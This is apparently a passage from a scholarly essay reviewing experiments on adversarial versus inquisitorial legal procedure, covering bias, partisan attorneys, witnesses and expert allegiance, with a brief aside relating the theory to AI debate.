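The waiting explanation assumes that people who know they have heard only one side will hold back. Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky tested something close to this in 1996. They gave people short accounts of legal disputes, with arguments from one side or from both, and asked them to predict how a jury that had heard both sides would decide. The people who had read one side leaned towards it, even though they knew they were missing the other side and could often have guessed much of what it would contain. They were also more confident than the people who had read both sides, although their predictions were worse.

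So just knowing that there is another side isn't enough protection. Engel and colleagues' figures suggest the same. They told participants explicitly that they had seen half the evidence, and the share leaning towards guilt still ranged from 12 to 60 per cent depending on which half it was. Neither experiment quite rules out that listeners wait for the other side before making up their minds. Brenner's participants were never going to hear the other side, and Engel's had to say which way the available evidence pointed, so someone who was waiting might have answered "guilty, so far" without being committed to it. But a silent defender probably does less to restrain a listener than the theory requires.

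An older experiment suggests that awareness of a dispute can change the effect of speaking order. In a 1962 study that Engel and colleagues describe, Chester Insko had mock jurors read prosecution and defence statements, some of which addressed the other side's evidence and some of which ignored it. Going last helped only when the first statement had ignored the opposing evidence and the second had answered it. When Insko made the jurors aware of the dispute at the outset, going first helped a side that addressed the opposing evidence if the other side ignored it. So what an advocate says about the other side's case seems to matter, as well as when the advocate speaks. The presenters in the tavern case never answered each other, so rebuttal can't be what helped their listeners.

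A second presenter might also help by making listeners think through the other verdict. In a 1984 study by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, people who already supported or opposed the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder, some of it favourable to each view. People in this position usually find the research on their own side more convincing. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and objective as possible, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Asking people to be fair did little to reduce the bias, but asking them to consider the opposite result reduced it substantially.

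This fits the bias experiment rather well. People who weigh evidence unfairly usually think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing specific to do, whereas an opponent gives them a specific alternative to think about. But the analogy has a weakness. The lone presenter also read out all twenty-five favourable facts, so the students who heard two presenters did not receive more of "the opposite". At most they received an earlier hint that it was coming, and nobody told them what to do with the hint.

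The last line of research concerns the unfair weighing of evidence, which the discounting explanation depends on. Psychologists who study *coherence-based reasoning* argue that people faced with conflicting evidence build a story from it to make sense of it. As the story forms, it also changes how strong each piece of evidence seems, until most of it appears to support the same conclusion. This happens largely without awareness, so people can be biased even when they feel impartial.

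To measure it, Engel and colleagues had participants rate the evidence twice. Before the case, participants rated the same kinds of clue in everyday settings. For example, they might read that a witness was 99 per cent sure of having seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague, and rate how far this showed that the person had done so. After giving their verdict, they rated the corresponding evidence about the theft. The ratings moved towards the verdict each person had chosen, by an average of 0.42 points on a scale from −5 to 5 in the first study and 0.57 in the second. These shifts are reliable but small, about four or five per cent of the scale for each item, though they could add up over a dozen or fifty items.

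Ratings that people give after a verdict might only reflect their efforts to justify it. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo looked for distortion before the verdict. According to Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), both students and prospective jurors in their two studies interpreted new evidence in favor of the side they were already leaning towards. This is close to the process Fuller described, and primed students would have to do the same for discounting to affect their verdicts.

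The shifts were about the same size in every order Engel and colleagues tested. If hearing the other side early interrupted this process, the shifts should have been smaller in the order that mixed the two kinds of evidence throughout. So mixing the evidence changed the verdicts without making people weigh it more fairly. However, the participants read unattributed items on a screen, so they had no partisan to distrust.

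## What the critics said the experiment had measured

All of these explanations assume that a student reading out fifty facts can stand in for an inquisitorial court. Thibaut and Walker based large claims partly on that assumption. According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), they concluded from their whole series of experiments that adversarial procedure was better both at establishing the facts of a case and at combating bias.

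Legal scholars began to object almost at once. In 1973 the University of Colorado Law Review published *Legal decisionmaking and bias: a critique of an experiment*, by a member of Melbourne Law School. Damaska published a detailed critique in 1975. He accepted that the students had behaved as Thibaut, Walker and Lind reported, but disputed their description of what the students had been doing.

### Settled facts and a silent judge

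In most trials the court has to work out what happened before it can decide whether the conduct was lawful. Witnesses forget things and contradict each other, and someone has to decide whom to believe. The students didn't have to do any of this, because they received the fifty statements as true. Damaska concluded that the experiment had compared two ways of announcing the results of a finished investigation. He thought this was closer to closing argument than to the presentation of evidence, though not quite the same, since a judge doesn't have to accept the facts a lawyer relies on in closing.

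A prior leaning can do more harm when the facts are in doubt. Suppose a barman testifies that the attacker was holding a bottle. A judge who expects guilt may decide that the barman is mistaken and disregard the bottle. A student who is told as a settled fact that the attacker was holding a bottle can give it too little weight but can't disbelieve it. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether adversarial procedure protects truthful witnesses from a sceptical judge or whether cross-examination makes their position worse.

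Damaska also objected that nobody in the experiment developed the evidence, as an inquisitorial judge does. He saw this as the essence of the procedure, without which none of its possible advantages can appear. In both conditions, the students only listened. They also heard the damaging and favourable facts in separate blocks, which is how partisans present a case. A judge who questions the barman will hear both kinds mixed together, because the barman who saw the first blow also saw what the defendant did next. On this view, both conditions were largely adversarial, and the second speaker only made the division between the two kinds of fact more obvious.

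Damaska also rejected treating the comparison as a study of closing argument in the two legal traditions, because continental courts hear opposed closing speeches too. The single-presenter condition thus had no counterpart in either tradition.

The experiment had no active judge, and adding one could have made inquisitorial procedure look better or worse than the single presenter did. An active judge may discover by asking questions that an expectation was wrong, or may settle on a view too early, as Fuller feared. Damaska thought that judges' awareness of this danger reduced it somewhat.

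Damaska thought the researchers had "promised one thing and delivered another". He accepted the narrower conclusion that when a case is close and its facts are settled, a two-sided summary does more than a one-person summary to stop people from following an expectation of guilt.

### Too little contrast, or too much

Diamond and Zeisel described the problem as one of construct validity, meaning whether an experimental condition represents the thing it is named after. But their complaint seems to have been the opposite of Damaska's. Damaska could hardly find a contrast between the two procedures in the experiment, while they thought Thibaut and Walker had exaggerated it. They pointed out that in a European criminal court the prosecution and the defence oppose each other and the lawyers suggest most of the evidence, and that some American judges firmly control the proceedings. They called some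 of the book's inquisitorial conditions "only parodies of the real world". Their example was a judge who learns about the case only by questioning the parties and stops after deciding that the facts are sufficient.

That example can't come from the bias experiment, because its decision-makers asked no questions. The two criticisms mostly concern different experiments, and Damaska's fits the bias experiment better, but part of Diamond and Zeisel's point also applies to it. The students in the single-presenter condition never saw anyone representing the defendant, whereas a defendant in a continental court has a lawyer who argues for acquittal. If seeing a defender is what weakens an expectation of guilt, both legal systems already provide one. The systems could still differ in how early the defender speaks and how much the defender controls, but the experiment didn't vary either of these separately.

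Diamond and Zeisel added that the best procedure might lie between the two extremes. For instance, a court could let the judge question witnesses first and then allow full cross-examination. An experiment that compares only the extremes can't detect the advantages of a mixture, even if one extreme clearly beats the other.

They also suspected that college students might be less willing than other people to give a third party much power over a decision. This worry applies most directly to the studies of which procedure people prefer, but they extended it to the rest of the book. A later study by Pauline Houlden, who had taken part in many of the earlier experiments, gives it some support. She asked psychology undergraduates and prisoners in a Florida county detention centre about changes to plea bargaining. Anderson and Hayden (1981) pointed out in *Questions of Validity and Drawing Conclusions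 from Simulation Studies in Procedural Justice* that the two groups' answers differed in several ways. Houlden's study was also about preferences, so it doesn't tell us whether prisoners, or jurors, would have resisted the priming more or less than students did.

### When following the leaning is the right thing to do

The tavern case had no right answer, so Damaska thought the experiment could not support any conclusion about truth. The researchers had appealed to the widespread belief that a biased decision is likely to be mistaken. Damaska replied that the students who followed their expectation might have been right about the defendant, and those who resisted it might have been wrong.

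Real courts also lack an independent check on their verdicts, so researchers who study them often measure consistency instead. *Enhancing and Restraining Accuracy in Adjudication* (Saks, 1988) cites a large American study in which judges agreed with the jury's verdict in 79 per cent of civil cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from two tossed coins. But a judge and jury can also agree because they share a prejudice.

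An example with illustrative numbers, none of them from the experiment, shows why the lack of a right answer matters. Suppose the priming persuades a student that the odds of guilt in this sort of case are 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Suppose also that each damaging fact is 1.05 times as likely to turn up if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. This number is the fact's *likelihood ratio*. Each favourable fact is equally strong in the other direction, and the facts are independent of each other. Under Bayes' rule the student multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each fact in turn. After twenty-five damaging facts the odds are

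$$3 \times 1.05^{25} \approx 3 \times 3.39 \approx 10.2,$$

or about 91 per cent. The twenty-five favourable facts then cancel the damaging ones exactly:

$$3 \times 1.05^{25} \times 1.05^{-25} = 3.$$

The table compares this student with one who starts at even odds.

| Starting odds of guilt | Before the facts | Halfway, incriminating facts first | Halfway, favourable facts first | After all fifty facts |
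|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 91% | 47% | 75% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 77% | 23% | 50% |

Both students handled the evidence perfectly, and they still finish 25 percentage points apart. Resisting the leaning would improve the first student's judgment only if the 3-to-1 odds were unwarranted. However, an experimenter who saw only the final column might conclude that priming had distorted that student's reasoning.

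The halfway figures also make it harder to interpret the interim judgments. A rating of 91 per cent looks like judging too swiftly, but it is what the first twenty-five facts support if the student doesn't know what is coming. Now suppose the student knows from the start that twenty-five equally strong favourable facts will follow. The right rating is then 75 per cent throughout, because the student can allow for those facts before hearing them. The table marked "defense" gave some students a hint of this kind. So the gap between the two conditions halfway through could have arisen even if both groups were responding sensibly to what they knew about the rest of the hearing. (It could also have arisen in the other ways discussed earlier.)

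A verdict depends on how sure the students must be to convict, as well as on how likely they think guilt is. If they may convict only when at least 90 per cent sure, both students in the table should acquit at the end. Damaska suspected that telling students to convict only if guilt was beyond reasonable doubt might have removed the difference between one presenter and two, even among primed students. He compared the evenly balanced case to the fable of Buridan's donkey, which can't choose between two equal haystacks until something pushes it.

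Even when a leaning is mistaken, removing it need not reduce the number of errors. Imagine a hundred cases with balanced evidence, in which fifty of the defendants are guilty. A judge who convicts them all makes fifty mistakes, all wrongful convictions. A judge who tosses a coin also makes about fifty, but only about twenty-five are wrongful convictions, and the rest are wrongful acquittals. Many people would prefer the coin, for good reason. Damaska himself distinguished between the number of errors and their distribution, and noted that how a system should distribute its errors depends on values other than the wish to find the truth.

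A mistaken leaning starts to reduce accuracy when the evidence favours one side. With thirty favourable facts and twenty damaging ones of the same strength as before, a student who starts at even odds finishes with a 38 per cent probability that the defendant is guilty. One who starts at 3 to 1 for guilt finishes at 65 per cent. In this example, the 3 to 1 leaning can outweigh a surplus of up to twenty-two favourable facts. An experiment with unbalanced cases and known answers could have shown whether a second presenter prevented such mistakes.

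### Whether the priming cases were fair information

Whether the primed students were wrong to lean towards guilt depends on what they had learned from the priming cases. Arguably, they had learned something relevant. The common law requires judges to use earlier cases in a similar way, and Damaska observed that English and American judges traditionally take their standards from earlier decisions rather than from abstract rules. If the tavern case called for a legal judgment rather than a factual one, the students may have learned from the priming cases how strictly the law treats the use of force, and those who followed these cases would have been treating like cases alike.

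However, the experimenters had assembled the series to create an expectation, so the proportion of unlawful acts in it was not evidence about real tavern fights. The students presumably didn't know this, so their leaning could have been reasonable given what they knew and still have had no basis in fact.

A stronger objection is that a *base rate*, the proportion of similar cases that turn out a certain way, is much less useful once someone knows the details of the case. Suppose nine in ten drivers who challenge a parking fine lose because the sign was in plain view. That rate is a good guide to a driver's chances if we know nothing else about the case, but a much poorer one if a photograph shows that the sign was behind a tree. Similarly, if most of the earlier defendants had acted unlawfully because they kept hitting someone who was already on the floor, the question is whether this defendant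 did so too, and the students had fifty facts about him.

This weakens the defence that the Bayesian example seems to offer the primed students. The example treats guilt as a hidden fact to be inferred from clues. That suits the question of who threw the first punch better than it suits the tavern case, where the students were given the facts and had to decide whether the force was excessive. The earlier cases could legitimately give them only some idea of how strict to be. But fifty brief statements can't contain everything about a fight, and under the subjective standard the students still had to infer what the defendant believed. So they had some reason to use a base rate, though probably less than the example's 3-to-1 odds suggest.

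Courts may also refuse to rely on an accurate generalisation. *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* (1980) mentions the American case *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a driver said that a bus had forced her off the road. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company had a franchise to run buses on that street. The court held that this was not enough to make the company liable. A procedure that reduces the influence of base rates may therefore be closer to what the law requires while making verdicts less accurate on average.

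### A filmed crime as an alternative

Damaska outlined an experiment that would address most of his objections. The researchers would script and film a crime, such as a drunken driver killing someone. They would watch the film repeatedly and list every fact a viewer could notice, and this list would provide the right answers. Other people would watch the film closely and serve as witnesses. The researchers could add a false witness to see how far a lie would distort the outcome.

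Each trial would have a single judge. Half the judges would first watch film clips meant to shape their expectations about what usually happens in such circumstances. The trial would then be either inquisitorial or adversarial. In the inquisitorial version, the judge would question the witnesses, possibly with the help of a short file, and perhaps bring together those who disagreed. In the adversarial version, skilled lawyers would prepare and question the witnesses, and the judge would stay silent. One lawyer would try to prove the facts needed for a conviction, and the other would try to prove those needed for an acquittal.

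The judges would hand in a list of findings instead of a verdict, such as how fast the car was going, and the researchers would check these against the film. Some judges under each procedure would be primed and others would not, so the researchers could see whether priming added more errors under one procedure than under the other. The 1972 experiment compared convictions in the same way.

The design has problems too. Damaska admitted that few Americans are trained both to question witnesses and to decide the case. Continental countries have such people but lack experienced cross-examiners. If each group used the procedure it knew, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the procedure or from the people. He also planned to compare accuracy only on facts that came up under both procedures, because one might produce more facts than the other. This is a fair measure of precision,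 but it ignores omissions. If the judge never hears that the street lights were out because neither lawyer wants to mention it, the omission doesn't count against the adversarial trial.

The proposed experiment would also change several things at once: who questions the witnesses, whether anyone has prepared them and what the judge has read beforehand. A difference in accuracy would show which version worked better, but not which of these differences was responsible. The 1972 experiment has an advantage here because it changed very little between conditions.

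Nobody appears to have run Damaska's full design. Researchers have since had people watch a filmed fight and testify about it later, but the design also requires primed judges, some who question the witnesses and others who listen to a cross-examination.

Damaska did not expect even a clear result to settle the argument, partly because the common-law and continental traditions disagree about what counts as bias. An American court tends to distrust a judge who already knows about the case. On the continent, such a judge is seen as more like a scientist with a working hypothesis, and becomes unacceptable only after closing their mind or acquiring a personal stake. So continental reformers have wanted to shorten the dossier rather than keep it from the judge. Damaska thought the 1972 experiment was built on a common-law view of bias. He conceded that his own proposal had a continental slant,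 since it separated the facts from the rest of the decision and rewarded precision about them.

### How the researchers defended the laboratory

Damaska reports that Thibaut, Walker and Lind knew their conditions were not pure examples of the two procedures, but believed they had achieved "considerable movement" towards them, at least on the inquisitorial side. It is hard to agree, because the decision-makers in the inquisitorial condition had no part in the inquiry.

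Lind and Walker offered a more general defence in 1979, the year Robert Hayden and Jill Anderson published another critique of Thibaut and Walker's experiments. *Theory Testing, Theory Development, and Laboratory Research on Legal Issues* (Lind and Walker, 1979) proposed that researchers should test theories of legal behaviour in the laboratory, revise them when their predictions fail, and test the revised versions. As Anderson and Hayden summarise this approach, an experiment has to include the variables that the theory mentions but doesn't otherwise have to look like a courtroom.

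This is a good defence of laboratory work in general. Two students at labelled tables may be enough to test a theory that people discount what partisans tell them. But Thibaut and Walker presented the experiment as support for Fuller, who traced early commitment to the judge's own role in running the inquiry. Testing that claim requires comparing someone who runs an inquiry with someone who doesn't. The experiment made no such comparison, so by Lind and Walker's own standard it left out the variable that mattered most.

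Anderson and Hayden replied instead that researchers can't dismiss complaints about realism and then use their results to recommend reforms. Thibaut and Walker had done something close to this by suggesting, as Diamond and Zeisel mention, that disputes over federal disability benefits, teacher dismissals and student suspensions should use adversarial hearings. Lind and Walker did accept that field studies and close simulations of legal settings were essential for judging particular innovations, so the two sides disagreed less about method than the exchange might suggest.

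Anderson and Hayden also warned that an experiment can't reveal a limit on a theory if it never varies the relevant feature. Suppose adversarial procedure works well for disputes about injuries but badly for disputes about contracts. Researchers who test only injury cases will find that it works every time, and may conclude that it works for all disputes. Even a conclusion about injury cases alone may be too broad, since the people in the test cases might all have been strangers, and the result might have been different for two sisters. The same caution applies to the bias experiment, which used one balanced self-defence case.

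They then distinguished three ways in which a simulation can fail to match reality: in its structure, in the social position and knowledge of the people involved, and in whether a lawyer would recognise the researcher's problem. Houlden, whose plea-bargaining study had prompted their article, replied in *A Philosophy of Science Perspective on the Validity of Research Conclusions* (1981). She said that they had misunderstood Lind and Walker, the nature of theory and her own article, and that nothing supported the threefold distinction. The categories do seem to overlap, since an inquisitorial condition without an active judge has the wrong structure and is also one that a lawyer would not recognise. But the objection about the missing judge does not depend on the categories.

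### Thibaut and Walker's later theory of truth and justice

In "A Theory of Procedure", published in the *California Law Review* in 1978, Thibaut and Walker gave up the idea that one procedure is best for everything and argued that the choice should depend on the kind of dispute. They were writing during a debate about whether the United States should have a "science court", a body that would settle scientific questions relevant to public policy without political interference. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, sets out their argument in detail.

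In a *cognitive conflict*, everyone involved wants the correct answer and gains if someone finds it. Thibaut and Walker took scientific inquiry as their model of this. In a *conflict of interest*, a better outcome for one side is a worse one for the other, as when two relatives claim the same inheritance. The parties will not agree that any solution is correct, so the aim is a fair division. Thibaut and Walker put ordinary civil and criminal cases in this category, including disputes about who committed a crime, because the state and the defendant want incompatible outcomes.

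They then classified procedures by who has control. *Decision control* is power over the outcome, and *process control* is power over which information the decision will rest on. The tribunal has both under inquisitorial procedure, whereas under adversarial procedure it keeps decision control but the parties have much of the process control. They recommended inquisitorial procedure for cognitive conflicts, arguing that a disinterested investigator can follow a single strategy for finding relevant information and is less likely to lose track of it. They recommended adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest, because the parties know their own circumstances and can present them in full, even if they do so selectively. For disputes involving both kinds of conflict, they proposed a two-stage procedure that would settle the questions of truth first and then those of justice.

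In the 1978 theory, the case for adversarial trials rests mainly on fairness, which is surprising given the earlier claim that adversarial procedure was better at establishing facts. Damaska's objection that the bias experiment showed nothing about truth therefore does little to weaken that case. The experiment fits the theory a little awkwardly, since a procedure that counteracts mistaken expectations should be useful to people looking for the truth. Sevier accordingly notes that the evidence on accuracy is more complicated than the theory implies.

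The theory also seems to count against AI debate, but the argument depends on having an investigator who is disinterested and able to follow the evidence. Someone who asks two AI systems whether a drug is safe wants the correct answer, as does everyone who might take the drug, so Thibaut and Walker would presumably have given the question to a single investigator. Irving and colleagues, however, proposed debate for questions that are too complicated for the human judge to investigate directly, and an AI system that investigates for the judge may not be disinterested.

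Thibaut and Walker's classification of trials is also open to doubt. An innocent defendant in a murder trial wants the court to find out who the killer was, and so does the public. Saks thought that most legal disputes involve both uncertainty about facts and conflict over how to divide something. Sevier tested the theory in three experiments and found that people saw a murder trial over the killer's identity as far more about truth than justice. They saw deciding guilt as mainly a matter of truth and deciding punishment as mainly a matter of justice. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal's decision when the procedure suited the purpose of the dispute. These findings concern public opinion, so they don't show which procedure gets more answers right.

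Sevier places disputes on a scale rather than in two categories. Factual puzzles, such as who committed a murder, fall near one end. Cases in which the court must compare someone's behaviour with that of a reasonable person fall towards the other, and people see these as more concerned with justice. The tavern case belongs towards the justice end, because the students already knew the facts and had to judge whether the defendant's response was excessive. Thibaut, Walker and Lind had therefore tested adversarial presentation on roughly the kind of question for which Thibaut and Walker later recommended it. The experiment left out the factual part of the dispute, which Thibaut and Walker would have given to an investigator.

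## What advocates and witnesses do to the evidence

Everyone in the 1972 experiment heard the same fifty facts, whether one person read them out or two. In a real dispute someone has to find the facts first, and lawyers, witnesses and experts all affect what the decision-maker hears. In 1973 Lind and colleagues reported an experiment designed to test Freedman's claim that partisan lawyers find more of the evidence.

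### Paying for facts

The participants, 104 first-year law students, acted as attorneys in a case much like the earlier tavern fight. In this version, Zemp knocked down his friend Adams and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass.

The students sat in separate cubicles and had five chances to buy facts about the case from the experimenter. They paid in points, which they thought would partly determine how much money they earned. Each fact cost more than the last, just as a lawyer has to work harder for new evidence after using up the easy leads. Each student then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

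Half the students had a client-centred role. Their job was to advance one party's interests, and they believed that part of their pay depended on winning. The other half had a court-centred role. Their job was to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers told each student which role the opposing attorney had. They also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side.

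When only 25 per cent of the facts were favourable, client-centred attorneys bought about 26 facts on average and court-centred attorneys about 20, a statistically significant difference. The roles made no significant difference when the evidence was balanced or favourable. Lind and colleagues think this is because a court-centred attorney can stop after forming a confident view of the case, while a client-centred attorney needs enough facts to win, which takes longer when three-quarters of them are unfavourable.

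The roles made much more difference to which facts the students passed on. Client-centred attorneys left out nearly everything that hurt their clients, while court-centred attorneys passed on roughly the mix of favourable and unfavourable facts they had found. To see what would reach a judge, the researchers paired the students and combined their selections. The table shows the share of facts favouring one of the parties.

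| Facts found | Facts presented by two court-centred attorneys | Facts presented when only this party has a client-centred attorney | Facts presented by two client-centred attorneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | about 33% | about 36% |
| 50% | about 50% | 60% | about 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | 88% | about 64% |

When only one party had a partisan attorney, that party always gained. Lind and colleagues compared this arrangement to German criminal courts, where the defence lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor less so. When both parties had partisan attorneys, balanced evidence still looked balanced, but lopsided evidence looked more even than it was, which helped the side with the weaker case.

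This last effect follows almost exactly from how hard each side searched. Against a partisan opponent, client-centred attorneys with weak evidence bought 27.5 facts on average, and those with strong evidence bought 17. If each of them passes on only the favourable facts, the weaker side's share of what the judge hears is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 27.5}{0.25 \times 27.5 + 0.75 \times 17} \approx \frac{6.9}{19.6} \approx 35\%,$$

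which is very close to the 36 per cent in the table. If both had bought the same number of facts, the share would have been 25 per cent, exactly what they had found. So when both attorneys hide what hurts them, their omissions can cancel out. The skew comes from the weaker side's extra searching.

Despite the extra searching, pairs of attorneys presented the judge with an average of 18 to 20 different facts in every condition, with no reliable differences between conditions. The results therefore support only a narrower version of Freedman's claim, because partisanship made people search harder for evidence only when their case was weak.

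Whether the resulting skew is a fault depends on whether the evidence the attorneys found first was representative. If an early search turns up mostly damaging facts by bad luck, two court-centred attorneys will pass the distortion on to the judge, whereas a worried partisan will keep searching and partly correct it. But the partisan will also keep searching when the early facts are representative, and the judge will then underestimate the stronger side's case. Lind and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Since they set the proportions of favourable and unfavourable facts themselves, their experiment can't show how often an early search misleads people in practice. Their court-centred attorneys were also ideal ones, with no stake in the outcome and no theory of the case to protect. An official who starts from a police file may well be less even-handed.

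Diamond and Zeisel objected that the students had only one case to win or lose, while a public defender has dozens. The defender may negotiate a plea for a client whose prospects look poor and spend the time on someone with a better chance. Diamond and Zeisel suggested giving each participant a series of cases and seeing where the effort went. The objection matters because the skew depends entirely on which side searches harder. If the two figures in the calculation above were swapped, so that the weaker side bought 17 facts and the stronger side 27.5, the weaker side's share would fall to about 17 per cent, and the adversary system would exaggerate the difference between the two cases instead of reducing it.

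Oddly, client-centred attorneys in the experiment passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when they faced another partisan than when they faced a court-centred opponent. Diamond and Zeisel thought the attorneys might be disclosing damaging facts pre-emptively, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own clients about a criminal record before the prosecutor can. Lind and colleagues thought the attorneys were so eager to win that they mistook some damaging facts for helpful ones. The data slightly favour Lind and colleagues' explanation. Attorneys who disclosed damaging facts as a tactic would have known the facts were damaging, but those who passed on more unfavourable facts tended to overestimate how much of the evidence was on their side.

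### Witnesses with a side

The students in the 1973 experiment could leave facts out, but they couldn't alter them. Testimony is easier to alter, since a witness has to put a memory into words and may do so after talking to a lawyer. Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar studied this in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (1980), using a design that resembles part of the one Damaska had proposed. They ran two studies in which psychology undergraduates played lawyers and witnesses. The witnesses, 52 in one study and 51 in the other, watched a fight on film. A different lawyer, either neutral or a partisan for one side, then interviewed each witness. The witnesses testified about the fight a week after watching it.

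In both studies, witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer skewed their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The effect depended on the lawyer's *Machiavellianism*, a trait that psychologists associate with a willingness to manipulate people. Partisan lawyers who scored low on it often got testimony unfavourable to their own clients.

Sheppard and Vidmar then had people who took no part in the interviews judge the case from the testimony. The skew affected both how they saw the facts and whom they held responsible. So a lawyer's role influenced, through the witness, decision-makers who had never met the lawyer. This goes further than the fact-buying experiment, which measured what would reach a judge but had no one decide the case.

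Two partisan lawyers might still cancel each other out, as the fact-buyers did when the evidence was balanced. But they would have to be about equally good at influencing witnesses, and these results suggest that people vary a lot in this ability. If a timid lawyer faced a manipulative one, the judge would hear a skewed account even if the real evidence was evenly split.

Sheppard and Vidmar thought they had probably underestimated the effect, because trained lawyers should be more persuasive than undergraduates. They also accepted that real courts may have safeguards the simulation lacked. Both seem possible, and which matters more can't be determined from a simulation. One obvious safeguard is that continental law strongly discourages lawyers from rehearsing witnesses.

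Keeping lawyers away from witnesses may not be enough, however. Vidmar returned to the subject with Laird in 1983, studying witnesses called by one side. *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) cites that study as one of several showing that taking on a social role can strongly affect behavior. If being "our witness" is itself a role, people may start helping their side before anyone has coached them.

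### Experts and the people who hire them

Expert witnesses have professional standards and established tests, but field studies had found that their conclusions tended to suit the side that hired them. Because lawyers choose their experts, each side may have hired people who already agreed with it. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) separated this selection effect from the effect of working for a side by assigning the experts to sides themselves.

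According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, researchers offered 118 experienced, practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on evaluating sexually violent offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do some paid consulting. Of these, 108 then reviewed the same files on real offenders. The researchers deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

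Each expert scored the offenders on two standard instruments. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending, while the PCL-R measures psychopathic traits and requires more judgment from the scorer. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the hiring side made no difference. The effect was larger on the PCL-R, as one would expect if allegiance influences judgment calls.

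This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies, because the participants were real experts who believed they were doing real work. They all saw the same files and the researchers assigned the sides, so the difference must have come from what the experts believed about their employer. The difference was an average, so some of the experts may have been entirely impartial.

Experts' choices about whom to work for can add to the problem. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would accept work in death penalty cases from the prosecution, the defence or the court. About 68 per cent would work for any of them, and 20 per cent for none. Another 9 per cent would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. Nobody would work only for the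 prosecution. The 9 per cent also opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone, scoring 2.0 against 3.3 on a nine-point scale of support. So some experts have taken a side in these cases before a lawyer contacts them. Neal measured which work people said they would accept, not how they evaluated anyone, so the survey shows how a skew might arise but not that it did.

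More recent results are weaker. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with training in credibility assessment a summary of a child abuse allegation. Each believed they had been hired by either the defence, the court or the alleged victim's lawyer. They rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100. The average rating was low in every group, between 19 and 32, and the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

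The hiring party did affect which evidence participants called most important. Those working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, on a scale from −1 (everything cited favours the defence) to +1 (everything cited favours the alleged victim). The difference was small, and all the groups concentrated on evidence against the allegation. German experts must try to rule out other explanations before they call a statement credible, which may have lowered everyone's ratings.

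Otzipka and Volbert were mainly testing a remedy for allegiance. Half the participants filled in a grid that made them compare every piece of evidence with three competing hypotheses: that the abuse happened, that the accuser was lying, and that someone had influenced the accuser's account. The grid made no significant difference. In earlier experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, asking mock experts to consider information on both sides didn't remove their allegiance either. This is discouraging because a similar instruction worked well on people reading research about the death penalty. The evidence for allegiance is also uneven, since Arbiyah and colleagues used Sauerland's materials and didn't find it.

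### After the advocate's job is over

In ordinary advocacy, a lawyer can present a case one-sidedly while privately seeing its weaknesses. Engel and Glöckner asked whether playing the advocate also changes what people believe, so that they misjudge the case even when they have good reason to judge it accurately.

They used the theft case that Engel later used to study the order of evidence, with an accused employee named Hans. In the first experiment, 149 students imagined that they were interns for the prosecution or the defence. They read the evidence and spent twenty minutes outlining a closing speech for their side. Their work as advocates then ended, and they had to predict how a real court had decided the case, with an extra €5 for a correct answer. (Engel and Glöckner had shown the materials to four judges in the German city of Oldenburg. Three would have convicted Hans.)

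Students who had worked for the prosecution predicted a conviction 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent of the time for those who had worked for the defence. In the second experiment, with 92 students and a €100 prize for a correct prediction, the figures were 56 and 40 per cent, so the gap hadn't shrunk.

The evidence is less solid than this suggests. The first difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone. The second was significant only after the researchers excluded seven students whose own verdict differed from their prediction. But the two experiments were very similar, and pooling them gives 61 per cent against 47. A gap at least that large would occur by chance alone about one time in forty, so the effect is probably real. The researchers paid the larger prize in only one case in ten, so a correct prediction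 was worth €10 on average, twice as much as in the first experiment.

The students' predictions differed because of how their ratings of the evidence changed during the experiment, not because they had looked up different evidence. In the first experiment, those who had worked for the prosecution lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by an average of 125 points on a 1,000-point scale, and those who had worked for the defence lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt by 55. Neither group much changed its ratings of the evidence that helped its own side. Earlier experiments had found the same distortion in people judging cases, but here an arbitrary assignment determined its direction.

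Since the Oldenburg judges would have convicted, the students on the prosecution side were right more often. Their role may have made them more accurate, or the defence students' role may have made them less so. The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show which. They show that the role influenced judgment, but because they used only one case with one answer, they can't show how often such influence leads to mistakes.

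Some evidence suggests that slower thinking helps. When Engel and Glöckner divided the students by how long they took over the prediction, only the faster half showed a significant bias. Perhaps careful thought corrects the bias, or perhaps people who aren't biased find the prediction harder and so take longer. A law requiring lawyers to take their time would help only if careful thought corrects the bias.

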